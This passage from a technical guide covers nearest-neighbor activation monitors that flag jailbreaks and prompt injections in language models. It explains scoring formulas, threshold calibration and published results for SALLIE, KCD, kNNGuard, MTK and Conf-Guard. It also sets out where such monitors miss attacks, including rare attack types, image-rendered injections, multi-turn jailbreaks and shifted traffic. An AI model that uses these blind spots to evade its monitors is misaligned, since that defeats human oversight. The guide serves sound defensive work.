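The exception is an input that nearly copies a stored example. At a distance of 0.01, that example has a weight of 100, while twelve others at 0.71 have a combined weight of about 17. This helps if someone reuses a known attack, but it also lets one wrong label decide the score. The formula divides by zero for an exact copy. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this in an image classifier by adding 0.00001 to each distance, though an exact copy still gets a very large weight. A minimum distance of, say, 0.05 would prevent division by zero and limit any one example's influence.

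Neither vote depends on how far away the neighbors are overall. If all the cosine distances in the example were three times as large, the scores would still be 0.667 and 0.652. An input unlike anything in the bank can therefore get a score of 0 or 1, just like an input with close matches.

### Distance to the k-th neighbor

Other scores use the distances directly. Let r₀ be the Euclidean distance from the new input to its k-th nearest harmless example, and r₁ the distance to its k-th nearest harmful one. The one-class score is

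s = r₀

With k = 2, the example input scores 1.000. The bank needs no harmful examples, and the two in the table don't affect the result. To tell whether 1.000 is high, the builder has to separately measure what ordinary harmless inputs score. In an early experiment, Hua and colleagues used this kind of score with k = 3 and a bank of 414 harmless examples.

Their main nearest-neighbor detector, K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD), is a two-class score:

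s = r₀ − r₁

With k = 2, the example gives 1.000 − 0.894 = 0.106. A positive score means the k-th nearest harmful example is closer than the k-th nearest harmless one. Scores range from −2 to 2, because two points on a sphere of radius 1 are at most 2 apart.

Applied to the same neighbors at a single layer, the four formulas give:

| Formula | k | Score | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 3 | 0.667 | 0 to 1 |
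| Inverse-distance vote | 3 | 0.652 | 0 to 1 |
| One-class distance | 2 | 1.000 | 0 to 2 |
| KCD | 2 | 0.106 | −2 to 2 |

A threshold chosen for one of these formulas is meaningless for another.

### Why the difference approximates a likelihood ratio

Let p₁(z) be the probability density of harmful inputs at a point z in activation space, roughly how concentrated they are there, and p₀(z) the density of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is p₁(z)/p₀(z). The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that flagging the inputs with the highest likelihood ratios catches the largest share of harmful inputs that any detector using the same activations could catch at a given false-positive rate.

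Nearest neighbors provide a way to estimate the densities. If a ball around z has to be large before it contains k harmful examples, harmful examples must be sparse there. In a space with m dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius r is cr^m for some constant c. If the bank has n₁ harmful examples, the estimated density is the share of them inside the ball divided by its volume:

p₁(z) ≈ k / (n₁ c r₁^m)

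The same formula with n₀ and r₀ gives the harmless density. In the logarithm of their ratio, k and c cancel:

log (p₁/p₀) ≈ m (log r₀ − log r₁) + log (n₀/n₁)

The last term is the same for every input, so it affects the threshold but not the ranking. Up to this constant and the factor m, the log-likelihood ratio is the difference between the logarithms of the two distances. KCD leaves out the logarithms and uses the difference between the distances themselves.

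Hua and colleagues justify this shortcut by noting that the logarithm is an increasing function. This means r₀ − r₁ and log r₀ − log r₁ have the same sign, but they can still rank inputs differently. If the cosine distances in the example tripled, the KCD score would rise from 0.106 to 0.183, while the difference in logarithms would stay at 0.112. KCD therefore exaggerates the evidence for inputs that are far from both classes. The two versions rank inputs similarly when r₀ and r₁ are close and their average is about the same for every input. A builder can easily compute both and compare them on validation data.

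Even with the logarithms, the estimate depends on several conditions:

- The density must be roughly constant inside each ball, which requires many examples or few dimensions. A cosine distance of 0.71 gives a radius of 1.19, more than half the maximum of 2.
- Both classes must vary in about the same number of directions. If most of the harmful examples come from a few templates, they may vary in far fewer directions than the harmless ones, and a single m won't fit both.
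- The bank must resemble the inputs the monitor will face. Otherwise p₁ describes the attacks the builder collected, and the lemma promises nothing about new ones.

The example also shows why a KCD score isn't a probability. With equally large classes, distances of 1.000 and 0.894 imply a likelihood ratio of 1.118^m, where m is the number of directions in which the activations effectively vary. The ratio is about 1.7 if m is 5 and about 9 if m is 20. If m were 256, the full dimension of Hua and colleagues' projection, the ratio would be more than a trillion, which is absurd for an input with such mixed neighbors.

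Hua and colleagues also estimated the two densities without nearest neighbors, by fitting a Gaussian distribution (a bell-shaped cloud) to each source dataset and comparing an input's distances to the nearest harmless and nearest harmful cloud. On LLaVA's layer 16, this version had an average AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.977 for KCD, although KCD had a lower FPR at its chosen threshold (10% against 15%). An even simpler version keeps only one average vector, or prototype, per class, so the difference in squared distances is a weighted sum of coordinates, as in a linear probe.

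### Unequal class sizes

A vote leans toward the class with more examples in the bank. With n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless examples, the expected harmful share among a new input's neighbors is

s ≈ n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

The vote would be the probability that the input is harmful if harmful inputs were as common in real traffic as they are in the bank. They are usually much rarer, so a vote of 0.667 doesn't mean a 67% chance that the input is harmful.

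To correct for the bank's proportions, the builder can divide each class's votes by the size of the class. If a neighbors are harmful and b are harmless, the corrected score is

s′ = (a/n₁) / (a/n₁ + b/n₀)

SALLIE's bank has 2.25 harmless examples for every harmful one, so each harmful vote should count 2.25 times as much as a harmless one. Two harmful neighbors out of three would then give a score of 0.82 instead of 0.67, and one out of three would give 0.53 instead of 0.33. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the correction would change the decision from harmless to harmful for every input with one harmful neighbor.

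The share of harmful examples near the input matters more than the share in the whole bank. Because text and images occupy different regions of activation space, a text prompt's neighbors will mostly be other text prompts. By Azov and colleagues' dataset counts, 28% of the text examples are harmful, compared with 36% of the examples with images. The same vote is therefore stronger evidence of harm for a text prompt than for a prompt with an image. SALLIE's separate thresholds for text and images can correct for much of this difference.

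At a single layer, the correction never changes the ranking of inputs, so it is unnecessary if the threshold is tuned on validation data. With several layers, correcting each one before averaging can change the ranking. The distance-based formula is simpler here because unequal class sizes only add the constant log (n₀/n₁) to the estimated log-likelihood ratio. With KCD's plain difference, the shift is only roughly constant.

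### Small and large k

A small k lets the monitor detect a rare kind of attack from a few close examples, but makes it sensitive to wrong labels. A larger k reduces the effect of those errors but includes examples less similar to the input. If k equals the size of the bank, an unweighted vote gives every input the same score, which is the fraction of the bank labeled harmful.

Scores are less noisy when k is larger. If the true harmful share around an input is one half and the neighbors' labels are independent, the standard deviation of a plain vote is 0.5/√k, which is 0.29 for k = 3, 0.14 for k = 13 and 0.07 for k = 50. For the distance-based estimate of the log-likelihood ratio, the standard deviation is about √(2/k) when k is large. With k = 50, the estimated ratio is typically off by a factor of about 1.2. With k = 2, as in the example, the factor is about 3, so a score of 0.106 is weak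 evidence by itself.

A large k can also make rare attacks impossible to detect. In a plain vote with k = 13, at least seven of a prompt's neighbors must be harmful examples for the monitor to flag it. If kNNGuard's 50 harmful examples cover ten types of harm equally, each type has only five. The monitor can then flag an unusual attack only if harmful examples of other types are also nearby, or if examples of its own type are close enough for inverse-distance weighting to let them outweigh the harmless neighbors. After a missed attack, an operator may therefore need to add only two examples with k = 3 but seven with k = 13.

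Published results don't establish one best value of k. Hua and colleagues tried values from 10 to 100 for KCD, on two layers each of LLaVA and InternVL3, and found that performance settled at around k = 50. Their bank had 1,000 examples per class, so 50 neighbors made up 5% of a class. When Azov and colleagues reimplemented KCD, they used the 40th neighbor in the much larger SALLIE bank, where 40 neighbors make up only 0.2% of the harmful examples. The same k can therefore cover a much smaller region in a larger bank.

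For SALLIE itself, Azov and colleagues tried only k values of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. They tuned each of three models separately for text and images, and selected the largest value, 11, in three of the six cases and the smallest, 3, in one. Values above 11 might have worked better, especially for images, where they selected 11 on two models and 9 on the third. But the exact choice may not matter much. When they searched for settings that two models could share, 53 of 175 combinations of k, compression and layers met the FPR limit for text, and 74 did for images.

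One result from Hua and colleagues seems to contradict the argument about rare attacks. KCD failed on jailbreaks that build up over several turns of conversation, but it improved greatly after they added 5 to 10 examples to the training data, even though k was 50. Adding five examples can't make the distance to the 50th-nearest harmful example smaller than the distance to the 45th-nearest was before. The improvement probably came from retraining the learned projection, which could move the new attacks closer to the old ones. A monitor without a trained projection can't adapt this way, so it needs a smaller k or more examples.

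### Comparing SALLIE's vote with KCD

Azov and colleagues ran SALLIE and KCD on the same three models with the same data. The table shows F1 and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless inputs that pass. The KCD figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | SALLIE F1 | KCD F1 | SALLIE balanced accuracy | KCD balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.875 | 0.871 |
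| Gemma-3 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

SALLIE had higher balanced accuracy than KCD on all three models, though the margin on Phi-3.5 was negligible and KCD had the higher F1 there. This doesn't show that voting is better than subtracting distances, because KCD also used a learned projection and a single layer, while SALLIE used PCA or raw activations and averaged over many layers. KCD's projection is unstable between training runs, which alone could explain much of the difference. A builder can compare the formulas by holding the activations, bank and layers fixed and changing only the score, which takes little work once the distances are available.

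### Blending in a sentence-embedding score

kNNGuard's full version adds a second score from a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a text into one vector representing its meaning. It stores embeddings of the same 100 bank prompts, without the system prompt, and computes the same inverse-distance vote. Abdelfattah and colleagues added this score to make the monitor work reliably with a variety of language models.

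The blend favors whichever score is farther from 0.5. Call the activation score s₁ and the embedding score s₂. The confidence of each is its distance from the midpoint:

c₁ = |s₁ − 0.5| and c₂ = |s₂ − 0.5|

If the confidences differ by more than 0.1, kNNGuard uses the more confident score alone. Otherwise it takes a weighted average:

s = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂) / (c₁ + c₂)

The combined activation score of 0.57 from the example has a confidence of 0.07. If the embedding score is 0.35, its confidence is 0.15. The gap is 0.08, so the result is (0.07 × 0.57 + 0.15 × 0.35) / 0.22, or 0.42. With an embedding score of 0.30, the gap is 0.13 and the result is 0.30. At a threshold of 0.5, the activation score alone would have flagged this input, but both results are below the threshold, so the input is not flagged.

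This rule can fail because a score far from 0.5 isn't necessarily reliable. Even if an encoder's 13 neighbors had random labels, their vote would typically be about 0.1 away from 0.5. The activation score is also an average over nine layers, so it moves closer to 0.5 when the layers disagree. An uninformative embedding score can therefore override a useful activation score.

Ronchetti's results show both the benefit and the harm. On harmful prompts of up to 256 tokens, blending raised AUROC from 0.777 to 0.810 with Qwen3.5-4B and from 0.706 to 0.746 with Gemma-4-E4B-it. The table gives average AUROCs for the same two models on longer inputs:

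| Task and input length | Bank examples | Activations | Embeddings | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, over 1,000 tokens | Short | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Harmful prompts, over 1,000 tokens | Long | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Unsupported answers, 257–1,000 tokens | Mixed | 0.853 | 0.499 | 0.837 |
| Unsupported answers, over 1,000 tokens | Long | 0.607 | 0.489 | 0.515 |

For unsupported answers, blending in the uninformative embeddings removed nearly all of the activations' small advantage on the longest inputs. It did no harm on short inputs, probably because the activation scores were far enough from 0.5 to outweigh the embedding scores almost every time. The blend thus fails when the activation score is uncertain, which is when a second score would be most useful.

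On harmful prompts, blending activations with embeddings clearly beats activations alone, but embeddings alone usually do better still. Ronchetti tested five configurations on prompts of 257 to 1,000 tokens and again on longer ones. The blend beat the embeddings in one of the ten cases, tied in two and lost in seven, mostly by small margins. On this task, a builder could have dropped the activations and used a monitor that needs less compute and no access to a language model's internals.

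Builders should therefore test how well each score works on its own, using held-out examples of the task, before combining them. Ronchetti recommends switching off the embedding score when checking answers against a source, and the content-moderation results are an equally good reason to test the monitor with the activation score switched off.

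## Setting the threshold and checking calibration

The builder must decide how high a score has to be before the monitor flags an input, and the score's scale gives little guidance. When Azov and colleagues tuned SALLIE for images, they got a threshold of 0.95 on Gemma-3 and 0.06 on Phi-3.5, using the same examples and voting formula. Flagging an image took about 178 harmful votes out of 187 on Gemma-3, but only five or six out of 88 on Phi-3.5.

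### Why a vote of 0.8 isn't an 80% probability

A vote depends on the share of harmful examples in the bank, and attacks are usually much rarer than that in real traffic. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack. If half the bank is harmful, a vote of 0.8 raises the odds of an attack from 1:999 to about 4:999, a probability of about 0.4%. With SALLIE's smaller share of harmful examples, the same vote is stronger evidence, but the probability is still only 0.9%.

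Labelled test results give a more direct estimate. Let π be the share of attacks in real traffic, a the share of attacks that get a certain score, and b the share of harmless inputs that get it. By Bayes' theorem,

P(attack | score) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

In the invented results used earlier to explain error rates, all three neighbors were harmful for 60% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. A prompt with three harmful neighbors therefore has only a 5.7% probability of being harmful if π = 0.001, but an 87% probability if π = 0.1.

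To check whether scores match probabilities, a builder can group labelled traffic by score and measure the harmful share in each group. Papernot and McDaniel plotted such "reliability diagrams" for image classifiers. But if one input in 1,000 is an attack, 10,000 labelled inputs contain about ten attacks, too few to spread over several groups. Harmless inputs are plentiful, so it is usually easier to choose a threshold by its false-positive rate.

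### What a 1% false-positive rate costs

Take a million inputs, of which 0.1% are attacks, and a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% FPR.

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 8.7% of the flags are attacks. Catching all 1,000 attacks would raise this share to just 9.1%, while cutting the FPR to 0.1% would leave 999 false alarms and raise it to 49%. Even if the stricter threshold reduced recall to 60%, 38% of the flags would be attacks.

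Whether 10,940 flags are too many depends on what happens to the flagged requests. If they go to a slower automatic check, that check runs on about 1% of traffic. If a person spends two minutes on each, the review takes about 365 hours. If the monitor blocks them all, 9,990 harmless requests get no answer.

### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

To target an FPR of α, the builder collects harmless inputs like those the monitor will run on, scores them, and picks a threshold τ that at most a fraction α of the scores exceed. The monitor then flags any input that scores above τ. With 1,000 harmless inputs and a target of 1%, τ could be the 11th-highest score, because ten inputs score above it.

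The harmless inputs used to set the threshold must not be among the monitor's stored examples. A stored example is its own nearest neighbor, at a distance of zero, so it tends to score lower than a new input would, and a threshold based on stored examples would be too low. The builder should also set aside separate inputs for choosing k and the layers. Otherwise the chosen settings may just happen to suit the sample used to set the threshold.

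Unlabelled traffic includes some attacks, which push the threshold up. If attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, the effect is small at a target of 1%, but at a target of 0.1% they could fill almost the whole top 0.1% of scores, making the threshold too high for many attacks to reach. Only the highest scores affect the threshold, so the builder can read those inputs and remove the attacks.

Tied scores can make a target unreachable. In the invented results, a threshold can give an FPR of 1% or 5%, but not 2%.

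### How many harmless inputs it takes

If the true FPR is f, a sample of n independent harmless inputs produces no false alarms with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero false alarms in 1,000 inputs therefore still allows a true FPR of about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million harmless inputs.

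*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses the same calculation to find how many harmless inputs a builder needs to be 95% confident that the true FPR is at most α:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

| Target FPR | Fewest harmless inputs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With only the minimum number of harmless inputs, τ has to be the highest harmless score, which may be so high that the monitor misses most attacks. More inputs allow a lower threshold. With 1,000 inputs and a 1% target, τ can be the fifth-highest score. Using the 11th-highest would put exactly 1% of the sample above τ, but the true FPR would exceed 1% more than half the time.

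The inputs have to be independent. Five hundred prompts that fill in the same template provide much less evidence than 500 unrelated ones. In the study's test on a benchmark of web tasks, only 23 independent task templates had harmless runs for calibration, which was too few for even a 10% target. The study therefore set no threshold and didn't count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

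Checking a conversation repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor has a 5% FPR per check and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, after ten checks and 64% after 20. Calibrating the threshold on the highest score from each whole conversation or task accounts for this.

### How Azov and colleagues calibrated SALLIE

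SALLIE is the best-documented example of how a nearest-neighbor monitor's threshold performs on new data. It uses separate values of k, PCA dimension, layer range and threshold for text and image inputs. Azov and colleagues chose these values on validation data, then measured errors on a test set drawn from other sources or from held-out parts of the same sources.

| | Harmless text | Harmful text | Harmless images | Harmful images |
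|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference bank | 30,000 | 11,684 | 14,222 | 8,022 |
| Validation | 14,292 | 1,326 | 1,000 | 4,063 |
| Test | 600 | 913 | 460 | 646 |

The 0.1% limit on the validation false positive rate allowed 14 false alarms on text but only one on images. If a sample of 1,000 produces one false alarm, the true rate could still be nearly 0.5%. The harmless data also had little variety. About 98% of the text inputs were exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and all the images came from one dataset. The harmless test text instead consisted of passages with yes-or-no questions, general instructions and hotel reviews.

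Azov and colleagues compared three ways of moving SALLIE to a new model. Each model always had its own bank of activations, and only the settings differed:

- **Shared:** every model uses the same k, PCA dimension, relative layer range and threshold.
- **Threshold-only:** the other settings stay the same, but each model gets its own threshold.
- **Fully calibrated:** each model gets its own value for every setting.

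The shared settings were chosen using Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5. Gemma-4-E2B-it, a newer small model, was not used to choose them, so it tests whether the settings transfer. The table gives F1 on the test set.

| Model and input | Shared | Threshold-only | Fully calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3, images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4, text | 0.62 | 0.79 | not tested |
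| Gemma-4, images | 0.68 | 0.98 | not tested |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5, images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2, text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2, images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

On Gemma-4 images, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.61, with no other changes, raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.98. The monitor then caught 623 of 646 attacks and flagged 3 of 460 harmless images. Its scores already separated the two groups well, but the shared threshold was too high. A builder who gets poor results on a new model should therefore check whether the scores separate attacks from harmless inputs before replacing the bank or the layers.

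More tuning didn't always help. On Phi-3.5 images, the threshold-only version caught 630 of 646 attacks with no false alarms, while the fully calibrated version caught all 646 but flagged 49 harmless images. Full calibration compared 175 combinations of settings on only 1,000 harmless images, so it could easily have picked one that suited those images by chance. On SmolVLM2 text, no threshold met the FPR limit with the shared settings, so the F1 of 0.32 is for the threshold that came closest.

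### SALLIE's errors on the test set

The fully calibrated versions all met the 0.1% limit on validation data. On the test set, their FPRs ranged from 0 to 10.7%.

| Model and input | Threshold | Test FPR | Validation FNR | Test FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, text | 0.61 | 6.0% (36 of 600) | 4% | 23% |
| Gemma-3, images | 0.95 | 0 (0 of 460) | 23% | 29% |
| Phi-3.5, text | 0.65 | 0.5% (3 of 600) | 3% | 34% |
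| Phi-3.5, images | 0.06 | 10.7% (49 of 460) | 15% | 0% |
| SmolVLM2, text | 0.85 | 0.2% (1 of 600) | 26% | 60% |
| SmolVLM2, images | 0.96 | 0 (0 of 460) | 29% | 72% |

The 6.0% false-alarm rate on Gemma-3 text is 60 times the 0.1% limit. The validation set had more than 14,000 harmless texts, so chance can't explain a gap that large. The likely cause is that the Gemma-3 texts differ in kind from the validation texts. The zeros are weak evidence that the monitor stays within the limit. Azov and colleagues calculate that zero false alarms in 460 images is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8%, eight times the limit.

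The Phi-3.5 version's miss rate on textual attacks shifted just as much, from 3% on validation data to 34% on the test set. Calibrating on harmless inputs does not control this error, because new attacks can score lower than the ones in the validation set.

Some of the overall miss rates are much lower than the rates on particular sources. The Gemma-3 version missed 29% of image attacks overall. It missed only 1% of the 306 injections from VPI-Bench, a benchmark for agents that operate computers, so an operator who had tested only on that benchmark would have expected nearly perfect detection. It missed 24% of 200 jailbreaks that put harmful instructions in images. It also missed all 140 injections from Astra, a set of textual attacks that Azov and colleagues had rendered as images in a style absent from the bank, although the Phi-3.5 version caught them.

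False alarm rates also varied by source. On Phi-3.5, the monitor flagged 37% of the 60 harmless images from LLaVA-Bench but only 5% of the 200 from MM-Vet, another set of questions about images. On Gemma-3, it flagged 11% of general instructions, 7% of yes-or-no questions and no hotel reviews. A builder should report both error rates for each source, along with the number of inputs. If the monitor misses a source completely, checking the scores can help explain why. If they are just below τ, a lower threshold may be enough. Scores near zero suggest that the bank has no relevant examples or that the chosen layers don't carry the signal.

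### Calibrating on the wrong traffic

Public collections of harmless prompts are convenient for calibration, but they can be a poor substitute for real traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured the difference for several detectors, including MTK, which is closely related to the monitors described here. MTK's bank holds 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts. At each layer, MTK finds the harmless examples nearest to the new input and counts how many harmful ones are even closer. A second algorithm then scores how unusual the pattern of these counts is across layers.

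Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, the same threshold gave FPRs of 11.6% to 27.2% across four models. A likely cause is that 300 of the bank's harmless examples also came from Dolly. New Dolly prompts were close to them and scored lower than real-user prompts, which made the threshold too low. The small sample wasn't the cause, because equally small samples of real-user prompts led to lower FPRs. Calibration inputs should therefore come from real traffic, or at least from different sources than the bank.

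Recalibrating on real-user prompts brought MTK's FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average recall over twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 97% to 57% on Llama-2 and from 93% to 74% on Llama-3. With a target FPR of 1%, average recall was between 12% and 37% on the four models. None of the other detectors that use a model's internals did much better; the best average was 42%, for a linear probe on Llama-3.

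Recall on a single family of attacks can change abruptly with the threshold. One family adds an optimized suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of these attacks at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Its AUROC of 0.94 on this family didn't show that recall changed so much over a small range of FPR.

Changing the bank can shift recall just as sharply. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 harmful bank examples with prompts built like the suffix attacks, then set a new threshold. On Llama-3, recall for suffix attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall for suffix attacks from 44% to 32% and average recall for the others from 47% to 10%. Adding examples can quickly fix a missed attack, but the builder has to recalibrate and retest every other family afterwards.

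Other kinds of monitor have the same problem. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents based on text similarity. Its calibrated threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models, which would normally rule out a false-alarm rate much above 1.5%. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. In the AgentDojo tests in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a threshold meant for 10% false alarms produced 18.7%. That result would have had a probability below 0.2% if the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution.

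A threshold can't fully separate overlapping scores, even when it is set on the right calibration data. When Schwarz gave classifiers new thresholds chosen on same-topic pairs of requests, the classifiers still had error rates of 23% to 33%. To reduce such errors, the builder needs a better score or more information about the request.

### Conformal p-values

A builder can also put every score on a common scale by comparing it with the scores of n harmless calibration inputs. The conformal p-value of a new score s is

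p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

Suppose the three highest scores among 19 calibration inputs are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.40. If a new input scores 0.50, one calibration score is at least as high, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. If another scores 0.70, its score is higher than all 19, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. A monitor that flags inputs with p ≤ 0.05 would flag only the second input.

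If a new harmless input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It ranks highest one time in 20, so flagging at p ≤ 0.05 gives an FPR of at most 5%. This holds for any score, even a useless one that catches only about 5% of attacks.

Converting scores to p-values is convenient when an operator runs several monitors, because it puts their thresholds on a common scale. For instance, SALLIE's thresholds of 0.95 and 0.06 could both become p ≤ 0.001. But the conversion doesn't improve the ranking, and p isn't the probability that an input is harmless. Among 999,000 harmless inputs, about 9,990 will have p ≤ 0.01 by chance.

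The calculation needs only 19 harmless inputs for a 5% target, whereas the earlier table lists 59. With 19 inputs, the FPR is 5% only on average over all the calibration samples the builder might have drawn. A single sample of 19 has a 14% chance of producing a threshold whose true FPR is above 10%. With 59 inputs, the builder can be 95% confident that the threshold they actually use has a true FPR of at most 5%.

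The p-value is valid only if the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to have appeared in any order. Independent inputs from a single source meet this condition as long as the source doesn't change, and their scores can have any distribution. The 95% confidence statement also requires the inputs to be independent.

### Credibility in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

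In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel used p-values of this kind to compute the credibility score in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. For each candidate label, the method counts how many neighbors across all layers have a different label. The label's p-value is the share of calibration images whose count, computed for their correct label, is at least as high. The classifier picks the label with the highest p-value and reports that p-value as its credibility. Its "confidence" is 1 minus the second-highest p-value.

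The two measures can disagree. Suppose a monitor with only two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", consults three neighbors at each of five layers, and eight of the 15 are harmful. Seven neighbors then have the opposite label if the input is labeled "harmful", and eight do if it is labeled "harmless". Say that 30 of 750 calibration examples have at least seven neighbors with the opposite label, and 15 have at least eight. The p-values are 0.04 for "harmful" and 0.02 for "harmless". The monitor would choose "harmful" with a confidence of 0.98 but a credibility of only 0.04, because such an even split is rare for either label.

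Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbors per layer and 750 calibration images for their two datasets of digits. When they showed a classifier of handwritten digits images of letters, its average credibility was 6%, while the original network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 33%. For a classifier of house numbers shown photos of animals and objects, the figures were 15% and 52%. Low credibility was a useful warning of unfamiliar images. But on ordinary test images, the network's own probabilities followed its accuracy more closely than credibility did.

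However, credibility ignores how far away the neighbors are, as a plain vote does, so an unfamiliar prompt can still get a high value. If almost all of a safety monitor's calibration examples are harmless, the p-values will also reflect few harmful ones. Calibrating the harmful and harmless classes separately controls the error rate for each.

### Conf-Guard for conversations with many turns

Some attackers spread a harmful request over a conversation whose early turns look innocent. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) adapts conformal calibration to this case. After each turn, Conf-Guard scores the conversation so far, giving more suspicious conversations lower scores. If the score is at or below a threshold λ, it stops the conversation, and it can do so before the user sees the latest answer.

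Conf-Guard's calibration data consist of n malicious conversations, labelled to show which turns produced unsafe answers. The operator chooses γ, the share of attacks to stop in time, and λ is the lowest threshold at which Conf-Guard stops at least (n + 1)γ of the calibration conversations before an unsafe answer appears. With 99 conversations and γ = 0.9, that means at least 90 conversations. If a new malicious conversation is exchangeable with these, Conf-Guard has at least a 90% chance of stopping it in time, again averaged over calibration samples. The calibration treats each conversation as one unit, so the guarantee holds even if turns within a conversation depend on each other.

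Builders usually fix the FPR and accept the resulting recall. Conf-Guard instead limits missed attacks and leaves false refusals uncontrolled. A system that stopped every conversation immediately would satisfy the guarantee, and Conf-Guard does this when it has too few examples. For γ = 0.95, it needs at least 19 malicious conversations to avoid this.

Zhang and colleagues compute their scores from a guard model's output and the average distance from the current turn to its five nearest harmless turns. They measure this distance between text embeddings rather than activations. An activation monitor could supply the score instead, since the guarantee holds for any score fixed before calibration.

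The guarantee's usefulness depends on how many harmless conversations the system refuses. In one test, Zhang and colleagues replayed prompts from human attackers to a Gemini model that they had instructed to comply. When Conf-Guard refused 5% of harmless conversations, 47% of attacks succeeded, compared with 56% for the best guard model alone. The guarantee at that setting was only γ = 0.445. On attacks generated by a GPT model, the success rates were 3.4% with Conf-Guard and 3.8% with the best guard model alone.

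Zhang and colleagues also calibrated on ten attack strategies and tested on three others. Conf-Guard usually met its target but sometimes fell short, for example with LlamaPromptGuard 2 as the guard model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers hire red teams (people paid to attack the system) at random from a pool, which would make the conversations exchangeable. Real attackers don't come from that pool, and they can change their methods after seeing which conversations get stopped.

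### What breaks the guarantee after deployment

Exchangeability can fail without an attacker. A product launch in another country brings new languages, and users may start pasting in much longer documents. An update to the monitored model changes its activations, so the bank and the threshold go out of date. The monitor's decisions also change its inputs, because people whose harmless requests it blocks often rephrase them and try again, adding more inputs of the kind it gets wrong.

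The effect of new kinds of input depends on which inputs the builder used for calibration. New kinds of attack don't affect an FPR guarantee based on harmless inputs, but they can lower recall by any amount. Conf-Guard's guarantee is based on attacks, so new kinds of harmless traffic don't affect it but may greatly increase false refusals.

A rise in false alarms is fairly easy to notice because, when attacks are rare, the share of traffic that the monitor flags is close to its FPR. In the example of a million inputs, the monitor flagged 1.09% of them with an FPR of 1%. If that share rises to 3%, reading a random sample of flagged inputs will show whether attacks have increased or harmless traffic has changed.

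Missed attacks leave no such trace. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) looks for new kinds of attack by computing conformal p-values against each known source over a sliding window of recent prompts. But the method works on a stream of attack prompts, so an operator would first have to find the attacks the monitor missed, for example by reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic. At one attack per 1,000 inputs and 95% recall, that sample would contain about one missed attack per 20,000 inputs.

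## Flagging unfamiliar inputs without harmful examples

A monitor can work without harmful examples by measuring how far an input lies from harmless ones. The one-class score is r₀, the distance from the input to its k-th nearest harmless example, and the monitor flags the input if r₀ is above a threshold. Harmless examples are easy to collect from ordinary traffic, and the monitor doesn't depend on a list of known attacks. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) argue that this matters because new jailbreaks and new kinds of harm keep appearing, and a classifier trained on older ones may miss them.

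The main objection is that unfamiliar inputs may be harmless and harmful ones may look familiar. For example, a radiologist's question about a scan may be unlike anything in the reference bank, while a jailbreak may read like an ordinary request for a short story.

A bank of harmless examples gives an estimate of p₀, the density of harmless inputs, but no information about p₁, the density of harmful ones. Ranking inputs by r₀ amounts to ranking them by 1/p₀. This matches ranking by the likelihood ratio p₁/p₀ only if harmful inputs are spread evenly through activation space. In practice they cluster. When Chen and colleagues divided the harmless data for each of six models into 50 to 200 regions, half of the harmful examples fell into 2 to 9 of them.

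### Mahalanobis distance

The main alternative to neighbor distance is Mahalanobis distance. It needs only the average μ of the harmless activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The matrix Σ⁻¹ in effect divides the distance in each direction by the standard deviation of harmless activations in that direction. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another. An input 5 units from the average scores 0.5 if it lies in the first direction and 5 if it lies in the second. Its Euclidean distance would be 5 in both cases.

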